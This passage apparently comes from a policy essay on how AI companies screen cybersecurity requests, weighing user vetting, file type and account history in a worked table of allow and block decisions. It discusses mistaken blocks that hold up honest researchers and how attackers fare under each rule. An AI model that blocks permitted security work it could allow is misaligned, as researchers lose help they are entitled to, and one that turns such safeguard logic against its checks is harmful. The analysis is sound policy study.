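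So vetting best separates her from the group, but it is also the most burdensome for her. She has to buy a plan, send her passport, let the company store her exchanges, and wait. If she then finds a serious flaw and the maker dismisses it, Anthropic won't help her build an exploit to prove her case unless she joins or forms an organisation that qualifies. She could ask OpenAI for Red access, or use an open-weight model, which is probably worse at reading firmware.

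### Giving the type of file a smaller role

A company could combine the type of file with other signals. The next table shows how this could work for a company that considers one malicious request as harmful as 500 mistaken blocks. It uses the invented numbers from the earlier worked example and two more assumptions: legitimate users are 20 times as likely as attackers to have passed vetting, and attackers are 20 times as likely as legitimate users to have asked for malware from the same account.

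| Request | Legitimate requests for each malicious one | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Source code, nothing else known | about 2,248 | Allow |
| Binary, nothing else known | about 167 | Block |
| Binary, vetted user | about 3,330 | Allow |
| Source code, account that has asked for malware | about 112 | Block |

The first three decisions match Anthropic's policy. The last one doesn't, because the written rule allows searches of source code at every access level, although Anthropic can ban the account. OpenAI's stricter limits for high-risk accounts are closer to this approach.

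Multiplying the factors works only if the signals are independent. If people who ask for malware also tend to bring binaries, the calculation counts the same evidence twice and makes them look more dangerous than they are. A combined score is also hard for users to understand. The researcher with the router would not know whether the file, her new account or the wording of her question caused a refusal, or what she could do about it.

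A default that vetting can override is cruder but more practical, because everyone can know that searching a binary requires approval and where to ask for it. A wrong default then delays an honest researcher by a few days instead of stopping the whole project. The type of file determines who has to show identification rather than who gets help. License Exception ACE works in a similar way, since once an item is on the list, most cases depend on who the recipient is.

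This works only if vetting is quick and open to the people the default blocks. Anthropic's two-day target for Defense Access is reasonable for a firmware audit, but not for malware that becomes inactive within hours. Its Red Team reviews are taking longer than their two-week target because of high demand. Anthropic could exempt easy cases from review, such as a developer who supplies a binary together with its source code. This would help an attacker little, since anyone who has the source code is already allowed to search it.
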